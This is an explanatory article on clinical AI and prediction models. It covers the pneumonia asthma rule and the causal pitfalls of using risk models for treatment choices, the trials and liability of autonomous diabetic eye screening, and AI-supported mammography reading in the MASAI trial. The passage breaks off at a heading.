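A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia must decide whether to admit the patient to hospital. US hospitals admitted more than 900,000 people with the disease in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to identify patients who could safely stay at home, which would save money and be more comfortable for people with mild cases. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models built for this purpose.

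The models used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. Each record covered 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All eight did well. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

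The researchers knew that overall accuracy was the wrong target. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained a program that writes if-then rules, and varied the penalty for labelling a patient who died as low-risk. When this error carried the same penalty as labelling a survivor high-risk, the rules classified 90% of patients correctly, but only because they labelled almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When the penalty was 30 times as large, overall accuracy fell to 45%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low-risk died, which is about 1%, the rate the project's doctors wanted.

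### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in one of the project's datasets, the rule-writing program found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. This surprised the team, because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. But the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that it lowered their risk of dying below the average.

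The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each finding a weight. Nobody could read what the network had learned, but the team assumed it had picked up the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected the network because it might contain similar errors they did not know about. For example, if pregnant women had also received intensive treatment, the network might have rated them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

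Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer method to the same records. It draws a separate graph of risk for each finding and adds up the values, so a person can inspect or redraw any graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. They suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier and more aggressive care.

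The evidence for the intensive-care explanation is weaker than the story's fame suggests. In a later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) writes that the project's doctors concluded that patients with asthma were "probably" admitted at once. He adds that people with asthma may watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia, in which case those in a database of hospital patients were less ill to begin with. None of these explanations shows that a patient with asthma would be safe at home, but they imply different risks there, so the team could not determine from the records what weight should replace the wrong one.

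According to Caruana, deleting asthma from the data would not have solved the problem either, because the model might still have learned part of the same pattern from related findings, such as wheezing. He recommends keeping such findings in the data and using a model that people can read and edit.

### Risk under usual care and risk under each option

Suppose a man with asthma develops pneumonia. Assume that 20% of patients like him die without intensive care and 5% die with it. The hospitals in the training data gave all such patients intensive care, so the model predicts a 5% risk of death for him.

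That figure is accurate as long as doctors keep treating these patients the same way. Of the next 100, about five will die, as predicted. The figure becomes dangerous when a doctor takes it as a reason to send the man home, because without intensive care his risk is 20%. If doctors sent 100 patients like him home, about 15 more would die.

A little notation separates the two kinds of risk. Let x stand for everything the model knows about a patient. The model estimates

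P(death | x)

which is the share of patients with findings x who die under the care that doctors usually give them. A doctor who is choosing between two options needs a separate figure for each:

P(death if sent home | x)

P(death if given intensive care | x)

Each of these is the share of patients with findings x who would die if all of them received that option. Statisticians call this a prediction under intervention. The benefit of intensive care is the difference between the two, here 15 percentage points, and nobody can calculate that difference from the model's 5%.

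The risk under usual care also depends on local habits. If doctors gave intensive care to a share s of such patients, without favoring the sicker or the healthier ones, then

P(death | x) = s × 5% + (1 − s) × 20%

A model would estimate the man's risk at 5% in a hospital that gave intensive care to all patients like him, 8% in one that gave it to four in five, and 12.5% in one that gave it to half. At all three hospitals, his actual risk is 5% with intensive care and 20% without it.

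The model can rank patients in the wrong order. A woman without asthma might have a risk of 8% at home and 7% on an ordinary ward, where hospitals have usually treated patients like her. The model predicts 7% for her and 5% for the man. A hospital following this ranking with one free bed would give it to her, which lowers her risk by one percentage point, and send him home, which raises his by 15.

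Whether 5% is the right figure therefore depends on how it is used. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many customers will die should want a model that counts asthma as lowering the risk, because the insurer does not plan to change anyone's treatment.

The Pittsburgh researchers had seen this gap. Because their records contained no patients treated at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and they stated this assumption explicitly. Ambrosino and colleagues gave the same warning and planned to test the chosen model on data that included outpatients.

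### Three ways to mishandle past treatment

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, argue that most prediction models have this fault when doctors use them to choose treatments. They describe "causal blind spots" in three common ways of handling the treatments that patients in the data had received.

Some developers ignore treatment, as the Pittsburgh team did. QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years, and British family doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). Its developers did not account for people who started statins during those ten years. A person may therefore appear to be at low risk partly because similar people later took statins, and the doctor may then decide not to prescribe them.

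Other developers include treatment among a model's inputs. A New Zealand model called PREDICT, built on data from more than 400,000 patients, gives a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but stopping the drug would not protect her. Doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk by itself and which the model does not record. A factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome is called a confounder.

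Adding more findings to a model can make it more misleading. In a British model of deaths from COVID-19, built on 17 million patient records, smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. Because the model also included lung disease, it compared smokers with non-smokers who had similar lungs, which left out much of the harm smoking does. Its developers warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but van Geloven and colleagues report that France almost excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

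A third approach is to use only patients who had the treatment, or only those who did not. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, found that all 58 studies included only people who had received it. Eleven of them still aimed to help doctors decide who should start ECMO. The pneumonia records had a similar gap because they included only hospital patients.

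van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, make the same case about cancer care. They argue that an ordinary prediction model answers the question of what will happen to a patient if doctors keep making the decisions they have always made. A doctor who consults the model in order to decide differently has asked another question. They criticize the American Joint Committee on Cancer, whose checklist for approving such models allows developers to leave treatment out. More data and more powerful algorithms do not close the gap, because both improve the answer to the original question.

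Both groups want developers to predict the outcome under each treatment instead. This is harder than ordinary prediction because the data must include every factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In lung cancer, for example, older patients are less likely to have surgery and also die sooner, so a comparison of surgery with radiotherapy must account for age. Randomized trials avoid the problem because they assign treatment by chance, but most are too small to give reliable figures for many different kinds of patient. Where developers cannot predict the outcome under each treatment, van Geloven and colleagues suggest limiting the model to other uses, such as planning care or offering psychological support.

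### A harmful model that still looks accurate

If doctors had sent the asthma patients home, deaths among them would have risen well above 5%, and anyone who counted those deaths would have seen that the model was wrong. But some harmful models would pass that check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients unnecessary side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. But these tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

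The following invented figures show the effect on 100 patients of each kind. They assume that radiotherapy does not extend survival for people with slow-growing tumors.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumor, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumor, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients have died within six months, and the model's AUC has gone up. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumors would do badly, and the hospital's response to that prediction worsened their outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and they prove that such a model can be harmful.

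Conversely, if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, fewer of those patients die, and the model appears less accurate. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest this might explain some poor results for models already in use, such as Epic's sepsis score. A hospital that judged models by AUC alone could therefore keep a harmful model and drop a helpful one.

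Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive six months and only 20% did. But calibration also changes when a model helps patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect.

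Models that lose calibration are often updated with recent data. In this example, that would lower the predicted survival from 40% to 20% and make withholding radiotherapy look more justified. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk for ECMO. If a hospital denies ECMO to every group with a predicted survival below 10%, those groups may do even worse, and nobody will notice if better equipment could now save them.

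*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can obscure whether treatment would have helped, even when it does not change the outcome. Some patients would die with or without further treatment, but if doctors stop treating them because of a prediction, their deaths look the same in the records as deaths that treatment would have prevented. As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from and requires hospitals to record when a prediction affected a decision.

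The formal results cover only a model that divides patients into two groups, at a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, but van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### How uncertain is one patient's risk?

The examples above take the model's risk estimate as given. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) tested how much such an estimate depends on how researchers build the model. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumor was cancerous. The models differed in statistical method, how the researchers measured tumors and handled missing values, which of three European hospitals the patients came from, and the random sample used for training. Each model then estimated the risk for the same 100 patients.

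The models performed very well across the whole group, with an average AUC of 0.93 when each was trained on 10,000 patients. For a single patient, however, the middle 95% of the estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average. A woman's estimated risk could be 5% from one model and 44% from another. With a 10% risk threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether to operate on a given patient.

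Increasing the sample from 400 to 10,000 patients shrank the range from 22 points to 4 when the models differed only in their random samples, but only from 46 points to 39 when they also differed in the other ways. The usual confidence interval around a risk estimate covers only the variation from random sampling.

Some of the spread comes from weaker models, a few of which had AUCs as low as 0.83. The researchers also generated the larger training sets artificially from about 1,000 real patients. They still think they probably understated the problem, partly because every model used the same six findings. Other findings would have placed each patient in a different comparison group with its own rate of cancer, so the researchers doubt that one person has a single true risk.

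This uncertainty is a separate problem from the asthma rule. Even if thousands of pneumonia models all predicted a 5% risk for the man with asthma, that would still be the wrong figure for deciding whether to send him home.

### Evidence that a rule helps patients

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a decision rule based on a prediction model is still justified if it improves results across a population, for example in cost-effectiveness, even if an equally good rule would treat some patients differently. This is a sound reason for a hospital to adopt a rule, but it is less helpful to a patient near the threshold who wants to know what her own risk estimate means. Barreñada and colleagues advise doctors to discuss the uncertainty with her.

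High predictive accuracy cannot show that a treatment rule improves patients' outcomes. Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel (2019), in *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy*, recommend a randomized trial comparing the rule with standard care. Their example is a rule for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel that can lead to major surgery. Patients with a low predicted risk of surgery would get one type of drug, and those with a high risk would get a combination of two. The trial would randomly assign patients to treatment under the rule or their doctor's usual practice, and researchers would count operations over five years.

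Such trials are rare. Doctors widely use Oncotype DX, a test of 21 genes, to decide which breast cancer patients need chemotherapy. Sachs and colleagues note that several randomized trials had studied the test by 2019, but none had directly compared using it with the standard care of the time, which was chemotherapy and hormone therapy for everyone.

If a trial is not yet possible, researchers can imitate one with existing records. Sachs and colleagues estimate the rate of surgery under the rule by adding two parts:

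(share at low risk × their surgery rate on one drug type) + (share at high risk × their surgery rate on the combination)

Suppose the rule gives one drug type to the 70% of patients at low risk and the combination to the 30% at high risk. If 10% of the low-risk patients and 20% of the high-risk patients would then need surgery, the overall rate under the rule is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%. If 16% of all patients in the records had surgery under ordinary care, the rule would prevent three operations per 100 patients.

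This estimate is reliable only if the records include every confounder, the statistical model is correct, and every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the treatment. The pneumonia records don't meet the last condition because they include nobody treated at home, so no analysis of them could show how patients with asthma would do there.

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial that would give a random selection of doctors access to the model and let every doctor decide as usual. Assigning patients at random to home or hospital would be unethical, because some severely ill people would be sent home. The model would have proved useful if the doctors with access treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well. *From algorithms to action* recommends the same design, with groups of clinicians, as the ultimate test of any such model. This design also measures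 what happens when doctors ignore the advice, which an analysis of old records cannot do. At least one pneumonia score, the Pneumonia Severity Index, has since been studied for its effect on care. The studies, with 6,773 patients at 36 sites in five countries, found that it was beneficial overall.

### What can the doctor at the bedside correct?

A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 5% for a man with asthma can overrule it if she knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. She can also correct a mistyped breathing rate or keep a patient in hospital because he has nobody at home to look after him.

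Her knowledge is less useful when the error is harder to see. The model combines 46 findings into one number. For an older man with asthma, it might report 9% when the figure should be 25%, and 9% would not look wrong to her. She may also have no reason to question the pattern the model learned about chest pain, which the project's own doctors missed in the 1990s. Even if she suspects an error, she cannot work out the right figure, because the records do not contain it.

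She would learn slowly from experience. If she sends home five patients who each have a 20% risk of death, there is a one-in-three chance that all five survive. In the radiotherapy example, experience would mislead her, because each early death would seem to confirm the prediction. Requiring her to approve every case would therefore leave the fault in place, even if she made none of the mistakes people tend to make when reviewing a computer's advice.

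The doctors in Pittsburgh caught the asthma error under better conditions, because they saw the rule written out in words at a project meeting and had time to think about it before it could affect any patient's care. Developers can enable this kind of check by building models that people can read and by stating what treatment each risk figure depends on. A hospital that wants to use the figure to choose treatments is responsible for finding out whether patients do better as a result. The doctor is still responsible for sending the man home, but she can judge that decision properly only if someone has told her that the 5% risk applies to patients who receive intensive care.

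## Diabetic eye screening: a diagnosis made without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, so guidelines tell people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. Fewer than half keep to the schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

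Michael Abràmoff, a retina specialist at the University of Iowa, founded a company in 2010 to bring eye screening to the clinics where people already go for diabetes care. Its product, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for signs of retinopathy. In April 2018 the FDA authorized it for use in primary care. It was the first software in any field of medicine that the agency had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the product is called LumineticsCore.

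### From photograph to referral

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with diabetes and no known eye disease visits her family doctor. A medical assistant photographs each of her eyes twice, once centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. The assistant needs no background in eye care. The operators in the main trial had never photographed an eye before and trained for four hours, according to the FDA's decision summary, available on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page.

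The photographs go to the company's server, where one algorithm checks within seconds whether they are sharp, well exposed and show the right area. If they fail, the assistant retakes them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A second algorithm looks for typical lesions, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines the findings into one result.

A positive result comes with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional. The other possible result is "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months", according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. If the photographs are still unreadable after drops, the software gives no diagnosis, but the clinic should still refer the patient, according to the label.

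Each answer is a diagnosis and a recommendation. The cut-off follows specialist guidelines, which advise yearly checks for people with no retinopathy or a mild form and a specialist's evaluation for everyone else. The family doctor doesn't interpret the photographs, but under the label she should review the result and advise the patient to see a specialist if it is above the cut-off. In *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, Abràmoff told Robeznieks that an abnormal result can also generate a specialist appointment automatically. The specialist then examines the patient's eyes, confirms or rules out the disease and decides with the patient whether to treat it.

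### The 2018 trial

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. After the software gave its result, a professional photographer took more thorough images of the same eyes, including stereo photographs covering more than twice the area and a scan that shows swelling in the macula. Three experienced readers at a center in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's result, and the majority grade was the reference standard. Patients counted as having the disease if either eye had macular swelling or more than mild retinopathy.

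The researchers could compare the two results for 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The researchers had recruited some patients because of their poor blood sugar control, to include more cases of the disease. After correcting for this, they estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target.

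Most of the missed cases were probably less urgent. The software flagged every patient whose disease was above the lowest grade that counted as more than mild, including all 16 with the most advanced form. But its sensitivity in the trial was lower than the 97% that a nearly identical version had reached on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to novice photographers, a stricter reference standard and a less selected group of patients.

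A patient who receives a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. For a positive result, this is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who don't have it. In the trial, where about 24% had the disease, the values were 73% and 96%. Among the 500 patients recruited without regard to blood sugar, about 19% had it. The corrected sensitivity and specificity give these results per 1,000 patients:

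| Share with the disease | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | Correctly cleared | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 174 | 26 | 74 | 726 | 70% | 97% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 | 816 | 51% | 98% |
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 88 | 862 | 33% | 99% |

In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, a positive result is right only about half the time, which is good enough for a referral but would be a poor basis for treatment. The negative predictive value is high in every row partly because most people don't have the disease. If 20% have it, a negative result lowers a patient's risk from 20% to 3.4%.

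The software gave no result for another 33 patients who had usable reference images. Ten of them had the disease, a share at least as high as among the other patients, which supports the rule that clinics should refer patients who get no result.

### Do more patients reach a specialist?

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomized trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21. One group had the AI examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other received a referral to an eye care professional and scripted advice on why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

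The 100% rate in the AI group is largely due to the trial's design, because patients were already in the clinic when they had the examination, which is also the product's practical advantage. Of the 25 patients with a positive result, 16 (64%) saw an eye care professional within six months, and the trial compares this with 22% in the referral group. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the patients with a positive result had just learned that they might have eye disease, while those in the referral group had only been told that they were due for a check.

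Many of those positive results were wrong. Judged against a retina specialist's reading of the photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that only 10 of the 25 people who tested positive had the disease. The FDA had not cleared the software for people under 22. Abràmoff, who has a financial interest in the company, co-authored the papers on both this trial and the 2018 one.

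*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that gives a cleaner test of whether a fast result helps. An AI system had flagged all 275 patients in the trial. Some were told at once, and the others received their referral advice later, after a person had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the second. Making patients wait for human review can therefore reduce the number who see a specialist.

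Even with the faster process, many people who are flagged don't see a specialist. Suppose that a US clinic screens 1,000 adults, 200 of whom have the disease, and that 64% of those flagged see a specialist, as in ACCESS. The software flags 174 of the 200, but only 111 of them see the specialist. The other 63 drop out after a correct diagnosis, which is more than the 26 people the software misses.

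Use of AI screening has grown slowly. The maker says more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025) cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had any AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023, though a billing code for it had existed since 2021.

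Accuracy in practice varies between products, so a good result for one is weak evidence of how well another will perform. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports that a Dutch study of IDx-DR found a sensitivity between 79% and 91%, depending on the grading standard. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026), a system called DAIRET missed none of the 25 patients who needed referral, although with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. A system in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a study from India, caught 78.9% of the cases that needed referral but only 26.5% of those with swelling of the macula. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most studies of such systems measure accuracy and not what happens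 to patients. Neither the 2018 trial nor ACCESS measured whether patients kept their sight.

### Why this diagnosis didn't need a doctor

The software's task was unusually narrow. The FDA limited it to detecting one disease, with one model of camera, in adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The software can return only a positive result, a negative result or no result. It also does not need to account for a patient's wishes, because a referral commits the patient only to an examination.

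Researchers in the retinopathy trial could also check the software's answers well. Readers graded the same eyes from images taken during the same visit, so neither later treatment nor the software's answer could affect the reference standard. Checking was harder for sepsis, because experts disagree about which patients have it, and for pneumonia, because the records showed only how patients fared under the treatment they had received.

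The FDA also considered what would happen after a mistake. In its summary, as Innolitics reproduces it, the agency reasons that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings give further chances to find a missed case. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should be having every year anyway. No patient receives laser treatment or an eye injection based only on the software's result.

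In a separate test, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, and 23 of the patients got the same result every time. This consistency is reassuring, but it also suggests that repeating the test on the same day would usually repeat any mistake. A test a year later is more likely to catch missed disease, which by then may have reached a stage that the software detects reliably.

The FDA's decision requires the maker to provide operator training and warnings about what the software cannot detect, and to have a plan for judging which later product changes could affect safety and require a new submission.

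### What the maker is liable for

Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, assign liability according to who makes the final medical decision. Clinicians make that decision when they use assistive AI, so they are liable for how it performs, while the creator of an autonomous AI is liable because the software makes the decision. Several FDA officials co-wrote the paper, though it does not represent the agency's policy. Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, go further by including the creator's liability in the definition of autonomous AI.

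The company adopted this position early. *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution* (Robeznieks) reports Abràmoff's argument that family doctors who use the system are outsourcing a decision and should not have to answer for its accuracy. Imaging Technology News reports that the company bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. The American Medical Association (AMA) agrees. The AMA's policy, reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), states that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage the risk of misdiagnosis and "must accept this liability".

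This division is sensible because a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs has no way to catch a wrong answer, whereas the maker can test the software and correct it. A maker that pays for mistakes also has a financial reason to look for them.

The undertaking is limited, however. The review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that Abràmoff and his co-authors would hold the creator liable only if the clinic used the product properly and within its label. Proper use remains the clinic's responsibility. If the woman already had a diagnosis of retinopathy, the clinic should not have used the software on her. If her photographs were unreadable and nobody referred her, or if nobody read a positive result in her record, the software's accuracy would not be at issue. In the example of 1,000 adults, more patients with the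 disease were lost after a correct result than because of a wrong one.

What counts as a fault is also unclear. At 87% sensitivity, software that performs exactly as its label describes still misses 13 of every 100 people with the disease. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) write that a developer could be liable for negligence, for example if it tested the software on its training data, or for breach of contract, if the software falls short of the agreed specifications. A patient who was one of those 13 might have difficulty proving either. The promise to accept liability helps her most if the contract or the insurance covers any wrong result, whether or not the developer was careless.

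Saenz and colleagues add that developers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to cover harm that its own staff cause. A clinic therefore has to read the contract to find out how much liability the developer has accepted. Saenz and colleagues expect liability to become clear only after courts have decided cases. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the maker's acceptance of liability innovative but exceptional, so a clinic should not assume that the maker of another product has done the same.

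### Chest X-rays and moles

Saenz and colleagues noted in 2023 that the European Union had approved ChestLink, a system that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. As in eye screening, only the negative cases skip the specialist. But "normal" is a much broader finding than "no more than mild retinopathy", because it has to exclude every visible disease of the lungs, heart and bones. Patients often have a chest X-ray because they are ill, and they may have no repeat scheduled for the following year. ChestLink also takes over work that radiologists were already doing, whereas many of the people IDx-DR was meant to reach were having no eye examination at all.

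Autonomous assessment of moles would be a narrower task, but there would be less time to correct a mistake. Melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, can spread within months, so waiting a year to check again would be much less safe than it is for early retinopathy.

### When nobody checks a negative result

In the example with 20% disease, the software clears 752 of every 1,000 patients, and no clinician looks at their photographs. Of those 752, 26 have the disease but go home believing their eyes are fine. A negative result may also end the search for other conditions. In the 2018 trial, 11 patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag 6 of them. It also did not flag 13 of 26 patients with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of vision loss. The software was not designed to look for either disease,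 but an eye specialist checking for retinopathy might have noticed the signs.

The product's maker, Digital Diagnostics, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the product does not replace a comprehensive eye examination and that anyone with blurred vision should see an eye doctor right away. The FDA expected patients to keep seeing eye care professionals as usual, who could find some of the missed cases. This is a weak safeguard because the product is largely for people who don't see these professionals. Some patients may also treat the screening as a substitute for a full examination. In the ACCESS survey, 85% of the AI group said they were likely to choose an AI examination next time, and only 57% said the same of an examination by an eye care professional.

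A stronger reply is to compare how many people with the disease reach a specialist with and without the software. In the example above, 111 of 200 did with the software. If the clinic instead referred everyone and 22% went, as in ACCESS, specialists would see 44 of the 200. If half went, they would see 100, almost as many, and could check for glaucoma at the same visit. The case for accepting unchecked negatives is therefore strong where few patients attend eye examinations and much weaker where most do.

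Having an expert read every negative would mean reviewing three quarters of all the photographs, and patients would again have to wait for an answer. Checking a random sample would take far less work. If 20% of a clinic's patients have the disease, it should expect about 10 missed cases among 300 cleared patients. An audit with better images that found 25 would suggest a problem with the software, the camera or the way staff were using it. Because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, the clinic could often call those patients back in time to treat them.

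## Breast screening: software that sets how many radiologists read a scan

In eye screening, no doctor looks at the photographs of patients whom the software clears. Breast screening programs have mostly kept radiologists in charge of reading scans, but some now use software to determine how many radiologists read each one.

Many European programs use double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. One reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. When the two disagree, colleagues discuss the case before anyone recalls the woman for more tests. In Germany, a single suspicious reading leads to a consensus conference between both readers and a head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography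 screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Recalled women have further imaging, such as ultrasound, and some have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for laboratory testing. Of every 1,000 women in the German study, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

Double reading requires two specialists to read scans that are nearly all normal, and specialists are scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast that it will reach 40% by 2028.

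### The Swedish trial

The main evidence on dividing up this work comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden that assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

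The score is a prediction, the diagnosis of cancer comes from the biopsy, and recall is an action that radiologists decided on in both groups. But the score also directly determined how many radiologists would read the scan, and nobody approved that choice case by case. On Liu and Liu's scale of authority, the software was advisory on recall (A1) and had bounded authority to act in assigning readers (A3).

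The table combines the final results with two figures from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarizes that analysis. The final detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
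|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled (first 80,033) | 22 | 20 |
| False positives (first 80,033) | 15 | 15 |

Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings. This saves less than 44% of their time, because they also examine women with symptoms and carry out further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that in Norway, even halving readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

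The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Readers missed some that were visible on the scan, while others were invisible or had not yet begun to grow. A rise in interval cancers would suggest that dropping the second reader had led to more missed cancers.

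MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would be accepted if the trial could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result narrowly met the criterion. It doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the difference could easily be due to chance. At the unfavorable end of the interval, AI-supported reading would result in about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

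Setting a margin is a value judgment, like the 2% failure rate that doctors accept when they rule out a lung clot. Someone judged a possible 20% increase tolerable in return for fewer readings and perhaps more cancers found early. The same data would have failed the test with a 10% margin.

The trial supports the procedure as a whole. It changed the number of readers and gave them marked images at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Perhaps the marks helped radiologists find many extra cancers, but they missed a few because some scans had no second reader. The trial also can't show how well the software would do alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan.

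MASAI is also far too small to detect an effect on deaths. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, which prevents about 1,300 deaths, according to University of Cambridge figures reported by Xinhua (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*). That is about one death prevented for every 1,600 women screened. At that rate, screening would prevent about 33 deaths in each half of MASAI, spread over many years, and the difference between two ways of reading the scans would be a handful of deaths at most.

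### The German study

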